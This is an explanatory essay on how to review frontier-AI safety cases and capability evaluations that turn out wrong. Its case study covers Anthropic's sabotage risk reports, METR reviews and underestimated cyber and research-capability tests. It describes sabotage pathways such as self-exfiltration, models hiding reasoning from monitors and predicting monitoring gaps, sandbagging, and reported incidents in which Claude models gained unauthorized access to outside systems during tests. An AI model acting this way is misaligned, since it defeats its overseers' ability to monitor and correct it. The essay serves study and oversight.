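# Reviewing AI safety cases and capability evaluations that prove wrong

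## What a safety case or capability evaluation claims, and what it means for one to be wrong

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the aviation, rail and car industries later adopted it. Since about 2024, developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems have begun to use it, some more formally than others, to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release or use internally. Much of their evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

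Some of these arguments and tests later prove wrong, which may become clear when a harmful event occurs, a better test finds an ability that the first one missed, or somebody discovers that a stated fact was never true. A formal review, or post-mortem, is an inquiry into why the judgement was wrong. It has written terms of reference and ends in findings and usually recommendations. What the reviewers should look for depends on exactly what the developer claimed and how the claim failed.

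### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments that the developer has met them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Test results or a checklist of good practice are therefore not a safety case on their own, because someone still has to explain why they are enough.

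Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model, and the worry is that it will help someone with little skill break into the computers that run a power grid. The company claims that the model adds no unacceptable risk of this. The simplest argument is that even with every safeguard off, the model cannot help such a person much. The evidence is a set of hacking tasks that the model failed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this an inability argument and wrote that developers at the time largely relied on it, explicitly or implicitly.

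If the next model passes the hacking tasks, the company needs a different argument for the same claim. It can say that the model has the ability but the safeguards work, because the model refuses such requests, a filter catches what gets through, and staff close the accounts of people who keep trying. Goemans and colleagues call this a control argument. (They also describe a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do the harm but will consistently behave well.) Evidence for a control argument has to come from people attacking the safeguards. It can become outdated in an afternoon if someone publishes a way around the filter.

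Safety engineers disagree about how much safety cases are worth. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a case used only to rubber-stamp a decision. They think AI developers are at risk of producing such cases because the AI literature concentrates on release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain a safety case from early design until the system is scrapped.

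### From a test score to a premise

Goemans and colleagues explain step by step how a test result supports a claim about the world. The developer begins with "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target, and picks the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. It turns each risk model into proxy tasks that a tester can set and score. For hacking, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The developer then runs the tests, with or without human helpers, and compares the score with a threshold such as the performance of a cybersecurity apprentice.

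In this chain, only the score comes directly from the test. To get from "the model scored below an apprentice" to "releasing the model is acceptable", a reader must also accept that the risk models cover what matters, that the tasks represent real attacks well, that the testers got the model to show what it can do, and that the threshold is set at the right level. In their notation, Goemans and colleagues attach such assumptions as side-claims to the step they support, and they call a reason to doubt any part of the argument a "defeater".

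Confidence in a safety case's conclusion falls as the chain of claims it depends on gets longer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a fragment of a cyber case with seven components, all of which must be true, and finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each. If the components are independent, 95% confidence in each leaves only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. Supporting the same claim with several different arguments might raise confidence in it.

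Safety cases and capability evaluations often judge a model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or change its plans. Developers publish these thresholds in company-wide safety frameworks. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer must show that its model is below the threshold and also justify the threshold by arguing that models below it are safe enough.

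The weakest part is often elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer-overflow flaws, a common kind of memory bug. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

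Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. A model that completes a task has shown the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find it. They make this argument most strongly about models that might act on their own and perhaps deliberately underperform in tests. They accept that the problem can be solved in principle for misuse by people, because testers only need to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, but they doubt that testers meet that standard today.

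A risk report gathers such arguments into one document. A developer issues it periodically to argue how high the risk from its models is and why. It is in effect a safety case for all the company's models together. Anthropic issues such reports, and METR, an outside evaluation group, has reviewed them.

### Five ways for a claim to fail

Such a claim can fail in five ways. These overlap, since a false conclusion reached by valid reasoning must rest on at least one false premise. Reviewers still need to ask about each one separately, because the repairs differ.

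The clearest failure is a claim that was already false when the developer made it. Anyone who wrote "this model cannot exploit buffer overflows" after the first GPT-4 Turbo test would have made such a claim. A review should ask what a competent tester could have found with the tools available at the time. If another week of work would have revealed the ability, the testing was at fault. If nobody yet had the technique needed to reveal it, the tests may have been reasonable, and the review should ask why the developer reported a negative result so confidently.

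A premise can also fail, leaving a conclusion that is unsupported but may still be true. For example, a company might argue that staff monitor everything its model does internally, then learn that the logs never covered one route. Nobody would know whether anything bad had happened on that route. Outside reviewers can find such weaknesses without waiting for an incident. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), for instance, judged one of Google DeepMind's premises to be closer to an intuitive analogy than an evidenced claim. When a premise fails, a review should establish who knew about the gap and when, whether the conclusion holds without the premise, and which of the developer's other claims depend on it.

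Some claims were true when made but have since expired. A safety case holds only under its validity conditions, which are the stated circumstances (model version, safeguards, use, capability level) it depends on. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year's expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding and for some further training, and must prepare a new case once the model exceeds those margins. Monitoring such conditions is hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how AI systems change faster than people can revise rigorous documents, with no common standards or tools for automating the work. A reviewer should find out whether the developer wrote down any conditions, who was monitoring them, and whether that person could withdraw the claim.

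A conclusion that held for the wrong reasons is harder to notice. For example, a company might argue that its safeguards prevent misuse when the safeguards have a flaw, and no harm follows because the model was never good enough to interest an attacker. The model was acceptably safe, as the company concluded, but the next one may not be.

Safety cases in older industries also contain bad reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues had two reviewers read three published safety cases, two on European air traffic and one on a Swiss store for nuclear waste. The reviewers assessed only the logic, not whether the systems were safe. They found fallacies in all three, though only two in the waste case. One air-traffic case used four premises to support the claim that the design of flight-crew training was valid, but only one was relevant to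 validity. One reviewer flagged 15 fallacies in that document and the other flagged 18, but only four were flagged by both. Some of the difference arose because one reviewer had stopped marking a repeated error, but a lone reviewer would evidently have missed a good deal.

If a conclusion held, but not for the reasons given, the reviewer needs to know what prevented the harm and whether it will keep doing so. No incident will prompt this question, so someone has to re-examine claims that appear to have held.

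The last possibility is that the probability was sound and the event was bad luck. Greenwell and colleagues offer a useful first distinction, between events the developer foresaw and judged improbable enough to accept and events it did not foresee. An unforeseen event reveals a defect in the safety case, because the case's total risk covered only foreseen events. A foreseen event may have been bad luck, or the developer may have badly misjudged its probability, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the event alone. It helps to know what probability the developer wrote down beforehand and how its other forecasts at that level have turned out.

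### How much one event shows

"We were unlucky" is what anyone would like to say after a failure, so it is worth working out how far an event should move a fair-minded reader. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about global catastrophes and the safety of particle colliders, begin from a point that is easy to overlook. An expert's estimate of a risk is the probability of the event *given that the argument is sound*. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", and the probability that a reader actually wants is

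P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Now take some invented numbers. A risk report is 90% likely to be sound. If it is sound, the chance of a serious event over the coming period is 2%; if it is not, the chance is 20%. Out of 1,000 such reports, the expected counts are:

| | Serious event | Quiet period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report sound | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Report unsound | 20 | 80 | 100 |
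| Total | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |

Before anything happens, the overall risk is 3.8%, nearly twice the risk if the report were known to be sound. The chance that the report was sound is 18 out of 38, or about 47%, after a serious event, and 882 out of 962, or about 92%, after a period without one.

The event therefore lowers a reader's confidence that the report is sound from 90% to about 47%, because the event was ten times as likely under an unsound report, but sound reports were nine times as common to begin with. The result depends heavily on the reader's initial confidence. Someone who had been 99% sure of the report would still be about 91% sure after the event, while someone who had been 50% sure would drop to about 9%. These two readers would still disagree strongly, and to settle it they would have to check the report's premises.

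A quiet period raises confidence even less, because most unsound reports (80 out of 100 here) also have one. With these numbers, it takes twelve quiet periods in a row to raise confidence from 90% to 99%. This assumes that the model and its uses stay the same throughout, which is generally not true of AI systems.

If a safety case claims that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely and the catastrophe happens, a flawed argument is a much likelier explanation than bad luck. Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance that its argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had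 been flawed. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case sets its limit for an event with 1,000 or more deaths at one in ten million per year. After such an event, a developer that had claimed to meet this limit would find it harder to blame bad luck than one that had put the risk at 2%. However, even overwhelming evidence that an argument is flawed does not show where the flaw is.

### Judging with the outcome in hand

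That calculation requires the reviewer to work out what was reasonable to believe beforehand, and people are poor at this. Once they know an outcome, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the odds at the time are known and fixed, which is called outcome bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the first of these on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Some heard a city committee discuss whether to pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch a drawbridge through the winter. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The other students heard nearly the same testimony presented as a trial, set after the city had decided against the operator and a flood had followed.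 They had to judge the odds from what the city knew when it decided. In the committee group, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, while 57% (29 of 51) of the trial group held that the city should have. The judge also warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no detectable difference. Of the students who heard the warning, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

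The experiment was small, and its trial setting may have widened the gap, because a trial invites blame in a way that a committee meeting does not. The wider record is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment on the bias. One, with 890 people, succeeded, and two failed.

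Outcome bias has held up better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and their odds. In one, a surgeon goes ahead with a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found a large effect of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who had said that outcomes should not count.

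Reviewers should still take the outcome into account. The event in the worked example was evidence against the report. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for having no systematic way of treating outcomes as evidence about earlier probabilities or decisions. According to Baron and Hershey, the outcome adds nothing about the quality of a decision if the reviewer has all the information the decision-maker had, but a bad outcome is a fair clue that something was amiss if the decision-maker knew things the reviewer does not. Access to records therefore helps protect against outcome bias, since a reviewer without the developer's internal documents has little but the outcome to go on. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in the studies that did reduce hindsight bias, people had to state reasons why things might have gone differently, whereas the students in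 the flood trial only had to think about it.

### Reviewing an incident and reviewing a claim

Reviewers of an incident try to find out which system did what, in what order, and what would have stopped it, while reviewers of a claim try to find out why people believed that something would not happen or that the model could not do it. Either review can be needed without the other, because a better test can overturn a claim without any incident, and an incident can fall within a risk that the developer had stated honestly and everyone had accepted.

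When a failure calls for reviewing both the system and its safety argument, the review of the argument tends to suffer. Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, observed that investigations of failed systems do not always reveal possible flaws in the safety argument. An investigator can find and fix a fault while the reasoning that ruled it out stays in use for the next system. The Nimrod Review, the public inquiry into a failed British aircraft safety case, is the best-known attempt to examine the reasoning as well as the accident.

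Reviewing a claim also assumes that somebody understood and believed it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this assumption is no longer safe. Developers decide under time pressure, and AI can now generate documents that read coherently but that nobody has understood. Reviewers may need to interview the people who approved a release as well as read what they signed.

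Three questions apply to every review of either kind. The first is how independent it is, including who chose and paid the reviewers and whether the reviewed body has a redaction right, the power to remove material before publication. The second is its scope under the terms of reference: what the reviewers may ask, what period they cover, which records and people they have access to, and especially whether they can examine the original claim or only the incident. The third is whether the reviewed body adopts the recommendations. It can state in a written reply, called a management response, which ones it accepts and what it will do by when, but outsiders also need a way to check later that it did.

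## Anthropic's risk reports: premises that failed after publication

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a safety argument about sabotage by its models in October 2025 and several more over the following ten months. They all concern the risk that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and thereby helps cause a catastrophe. Across these arguments, Anthropic dropped some premises, added others and raised its estimate of the risk. In August 2026 it also corrected a February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, after learning that one of its main safeguards had not covered a large amount of traffic for eleven months.

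### The pilot report of 2025

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of this kind. The report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its own safety policy. It covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and rests mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025, when Anthropic finished the draft it sent to reviewers (Anthropic, 2025).

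The team had originally planned a different argument. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said they meant to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that staff would catch it if it tried. He thought none of the three quite worked. If nobody monitored them or tried to stop them, the models of 2025 could already do a fair amount of harm through simple sabotage. The argument about intentions came closest. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign plans, but he could not rule out that something in a particular conversation would make a model depart from its normal character. He also said that neither Anthropic nor any other leading developer had all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling argument that staff would catch sabotage.

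The team instead listed nine "pathways". Each is a key action by a model, such as tampering with safety experiments or copying itself out of the company, that could lead to a later catastrophe. They collected a few dozen small claims about the model and the company's defences, then took a couple of pages per pathway to explain why those claims made it unlikely.

Most of the six months' work went into finding out how Anthropic operated, including who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. Bowman said this took conversations with hundreds of people. It also turned up a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the pathways. The team's earlier exercises on hypothetical models had missed constraints of this sort. The work delayed the safety case for Opus 4, which appeared when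 the model had been on sale for about five months.

METR reviewed the pilot with access to the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from Anthropic's tests, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion and finds the redactions justified on balance. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the issues before publishing.

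Their main disagreement concerned the model's written reasoning, the "chain of thought" it produces before acting. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might have misaligned habits it could act on without writing anything down, so people reading the chain of thought would not see them. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4. It also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence proved wrong. Reviewers need this information if a claim later fails.

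### The argument by August 2026

METR's review summarizes the pilot's three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work; it could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks; and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first claim was bound to become false as models improved, and it is not among the main claims of the August 2026 report.

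The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its sabotage argument with experience of earlier models and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing a subtly misaligned model, then turns to tests of the models' behaviour. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. In the full review, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model, including preliminary results from unreleased tests. In a report on its next major model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk as very low "but higher than for previous models" and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

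The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the most formal of the series, concentrates on Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, called Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. It defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person with full understanding would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of inputs and "context-dependent" if the conditions that trigger it are narrow enough for testers to miss. It is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it probably exists.

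Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part,

risk = probability that it occurs × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents.

Eight claims are meant to keep these terms small:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. They are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions and at choosing the right moment to misbehave.
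2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, deliberate attempts to create misaligned ones, the training these models received and the results of behavioural tests.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic is less confident of this than of claim 3.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
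6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent it even if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown.
7. The list of pathways, now eight, covers what matters.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately engineers misalignment into a model is low, so the analysis can leave it out.

Claim 1 is the most important. Anthropic acknowledges that if it is false, many of the others fail too. A model that can conceal its reasoning can also pass the behavioural tests behind claim 3 and evade the monitoring behind claims 5 and 6. Arguments that share a premise add less protection than the same number of independent arguments. For example, three hypothetical defences that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand if their failures were independent. But if all three were certain to fail whenever the model had strong covert abilities, and there was a 5% chance that it had them,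 the chance that all three fail would be at least 5%.

Claim 7 decides how far the rest of the argument reaches. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August edition, accepts most of the claims as probably true for now but rejects this one. Anthropic designed its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so good results on the eight tell it little about a ninth that nobody thought of. He compares them to a test set that the developer has already trained on. He also doubts claim 6, since pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has by definition escaped detection, and people seldom prevent what they have not detected. (Anthropic's "somewhat likely" is admittedly a modest claim.)

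Monitoring is especially important to claim 5, in which Anthropic argues that a model would have to think about serious sabotage so often before succeeding that somebody would catch it at least once. Automated monitors cover a large share of the models' activity inside the company, but Anthropic concedes that they do not cover everything and that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. A METR staff member who attacked the system found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring, but changed his mind because it meant that the worst known weaknesses were still there.

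### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but it raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

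This makes sense under the formula from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in which overall risk depends on both the risk if the argument is sound and the chance that it is unsound. Anthropic left its estimate of the first roughly unchanged but became less sure of the second. The incidents weakened an assumption behind several of the eight claims, that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved, though they did not refute any of the claims outright. Mowshowitz points out that the company learned its test models had open internet access only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. Of the five kinds of failure, this is closest to a failed premise.

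The size of the change is hard to judge because neither rating has a number attached. Mowshowitz thinks no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". METR's earlier review of the pilot used the terms loosely, calling the risk from Opus 4 "low" in its summary and "very low", for internal use, in the body. Without stated probabilities, nobody can later check whether events that Anthropic rated "very low" happened about as often as the rating implied.

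Mowshowitz also argues that the overall risk could not be "very low", because Claim 8 puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low" and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This holds if the overall rating is meant to cover every kind of misalignment. If it covers only accidental misalignment, to which Anthropic confined its analysis, the two ratings are consistent, but a reader who sees only the headline would not know that deliberate misalignment was excluded.

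Anthropic also gave a copy of its own model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft's misalignment section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, began by stating its conflict of interest. It called the section candid and largely faithful but criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This matters for claim 3 because good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence if the model has trained on that test.

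The model also objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and it disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published them alongside the section, largely unaddressed. An AI reviewer with access to the company's messages can find things that an outsider reading the report cannot, but this reviewer was one of the models under assessment, and its review would be unreliable if it had the covert abilities that claim 1 rules out.

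### METR agrees, for other reasons

In October 2026 METR published an outside review of the same section by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

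So the rating survived review, but much of the argument for it did not. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the August report reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons, and the rating holds only as long as the models stay limited. This condition matters because a company that attributes the rating to its safeguards may expect it to carry over to a stronger model, while one that attributes it to the model's limits has to assess the risk again for each stronger model.

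Those limits were already weakening a year earlier, when Bowman found the argument from inability "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage. He was imagining a model that nobody was watching, whereas METR was judging the chance of a catastrophe in the company as it actually ran, so both can be right. But METR relied most on a kind of argument that Bowman's team had found was no longer sufficient by itself, and that gets weaker with every release.

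The terms of this review were much more restrictive than those of 2025. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, although they made minor changes to wording and method in response to its comments. The unused veto still limits what readers can learn from the existence of a favourable review, because they would not have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked. The published criticism is harsh enough, however, to suggest that the company did not use its power to protect itself.

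The narrow access is the more serious limit. Someone who reads only the report can check whether its conclusions follow and notice where the evidence is thin, but has little chance of discovering that the report leaves out a whole system. The reviewers expected later engagements to have different terms, because Anthropic had hired them before it announced fuller access for independent evaluators.

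### The contractor traffic that nobody filtered

In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed an omission of this kind involving its classifiers, programs that check conversations with a model and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers so that Anthropic can improve the models. About 50,000 people had access, the vast majority of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

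The immediate cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking and, with it, the logging that would have flagged suspicious conversations for review. The raw transcripts survived, but nobody had a reason to look at them. Outside vendors hired the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers considered in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic wrote that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026, for instance in red-teaming (deliberately trying to get harmful answers out of a model).

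Once it knew, Anthropic ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The results narrowed quickly:

| Flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | not reported |
| From contractors' red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | all 62 |
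| Total | 1,197 | |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is decent evidence against widespread misuse and weaker evidence against a single careful misuser. The look-back can find only what Sonnet 5 flagged, so its value depends on how often that model misses harmful content. The red-teaming transcripts are a particular problem because Anthropic itself thought an attacker could have got work as a red-teamer. If the 30 transcripts were a random sample of the 378 and one of the 378 was malicious, staff had about a 92% chance of missing it. If ten were malicious, the chance of missing all of them was still about 43%. Reading the other 348 would have taken little work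 compared with screening 133 million exchanges, though a malicious red-teamer's transcript might look just like an honest one's.

A separate incident on the same platforms shows that contractors did not always stick to their assigned work. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few of them had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models without permission. For roughly two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took the models or any customer data. The classifier gap also ended in April, but The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap or whether the tip led to the discovery.

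Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. It now says that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it has changed its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". (The misalignment rating also went from "very low" to "low" between February and August, but that was a separate change.) The premise was already false when Anthropic published it, whereas the pilot's claim about unreliable models became outdated later. As far as anyone knows, the conclusion that no catastrophe would follow was true. On those platforms, it held either because nobody wanted a weapon or because nobody who did could get enough help, not because of the classifiers.

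Anthropic thinks this gap did little harm, but it revised the rating because, it wrote, the discovery points to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That reasoning is sound and applies beyond biology, since the misalignment argument also depends on staff knowing which systems produce traffic and which monitors cover it. Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic discloses a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

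### How far the correction goes as a review

Anthropic published an embarrassing error, reviewed the affected period, withdrew its earlier rating and explained why, which is more than many organizations do. The Next Web says it is uncommon for a safety report to correct its predecessor. Mowshowitz found the document mildly encouraging because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them all.

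By the standard of a formal review, the correction covers what happened better than it explains why people believed otherwise. The company investigated itself, and in its look-back it checked whether anyone had misused the platforms. Its inquiry into the claim, as The Next Web reports it, went no further than finding that the February report had not considered the platforms. A reviewer would want to know who allowed an internal setting to apply to 50,000 outsiders, whether anyone had tested that the classifiers were running there, and how the people writing the February report had drawn up their list of systems. Bowman's team had asked similar questions about sabotage and found the file-permissions problem, but nobody seems to have asked them about the feedback platforms in time.

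The follow-up is similarly loose. Anthropic said it was disclosing such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. It also plans to collect and analyse logs of all critical AI development activity, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. The logs could reveal other unmonitored routes, but Anthropic tied the plan to its models reaching a threshold for automating AI research, and Mowshowitz thinks the company is some way from completing the set of measures that includes this plan. The Next Web reports no deadline for a search for other gaps and no one outside the company assigned to confirm that it took place.

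Anthropic has had a way to commission such a check since April 2026, when it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers how reviewers are selected, when they start and what access they get. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out. METR's October review covered misalignment, and just over two weeks later METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined automated research with much fuller access to internal data. Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had found its own claim to be wrong.

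## Capability tests that scored models too low

Anthropic's argument about sabotage depends on its staff knowing what the models can do, which testers can easily underestimate. In 2024, Google researchers found that Meta's cyber tests had underestimated models' abilities. In 2026, outside reviewers questioned Google DeepMind's claim that its Gemini model could not scheme effectively, and METR twice objected to how Anthropic had judged its models' ability to automate AI research.

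### Meta's 5% and the arithmetic of repeated attempts

Meta built a set of tests on buffer-overflow flaws and reported that GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, reran the tests with its Naptime software, and the model scored 100%. Better tools raised the score by 66 points on the first attempt, and letting the model try again added the other 29. Barnett and Thiergart use this case as an example of weak elicitation.

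Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, thinks that Meta's model had no dangerous cyber abilities, but that Meta was completely wrong to believe its tests had ruled them out. A dangerous model might have scored just as low on the same tests.

He also found two large gaps in tests of AI research ability:

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
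|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-overflow flaws, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% (Meta) | 100% (Project Zero) | Tools and number of tries |
| Research-engineering tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Who ran the test, and how |
| Google DeepMind's AI research test | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | Number of tries counted |

Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on the research-engineering tasks, 0.03 higher than Anthropic's score for Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 differed by 0.30, ten times as much. With a capability threshold of 0.4, Sonnet 3.6 would have been well below it on Anthropic's score and above it on METR's. Anthropic did warn that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. He allows that there may be a good reason, but thinks the company should have given it.

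Google DeepMind got its higher score by recalculating the result to allow for several attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task each time it tries, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model with a 10% chance of success per try has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten times in a row, so it has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is about 10% if the chance per try is 1%, and about 97% if it is 30%. One company could therefore report the one-try rate of 10% and another the ten-try rate of 65% for the same model on the same task, without either making a mistake.

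The tries may not be independent, though. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10% on one try, and it would still score 10% with ten tries. A tester who wants the ten-try figure has to run the model ten times on each task, because the one-try average doesn't determine it.

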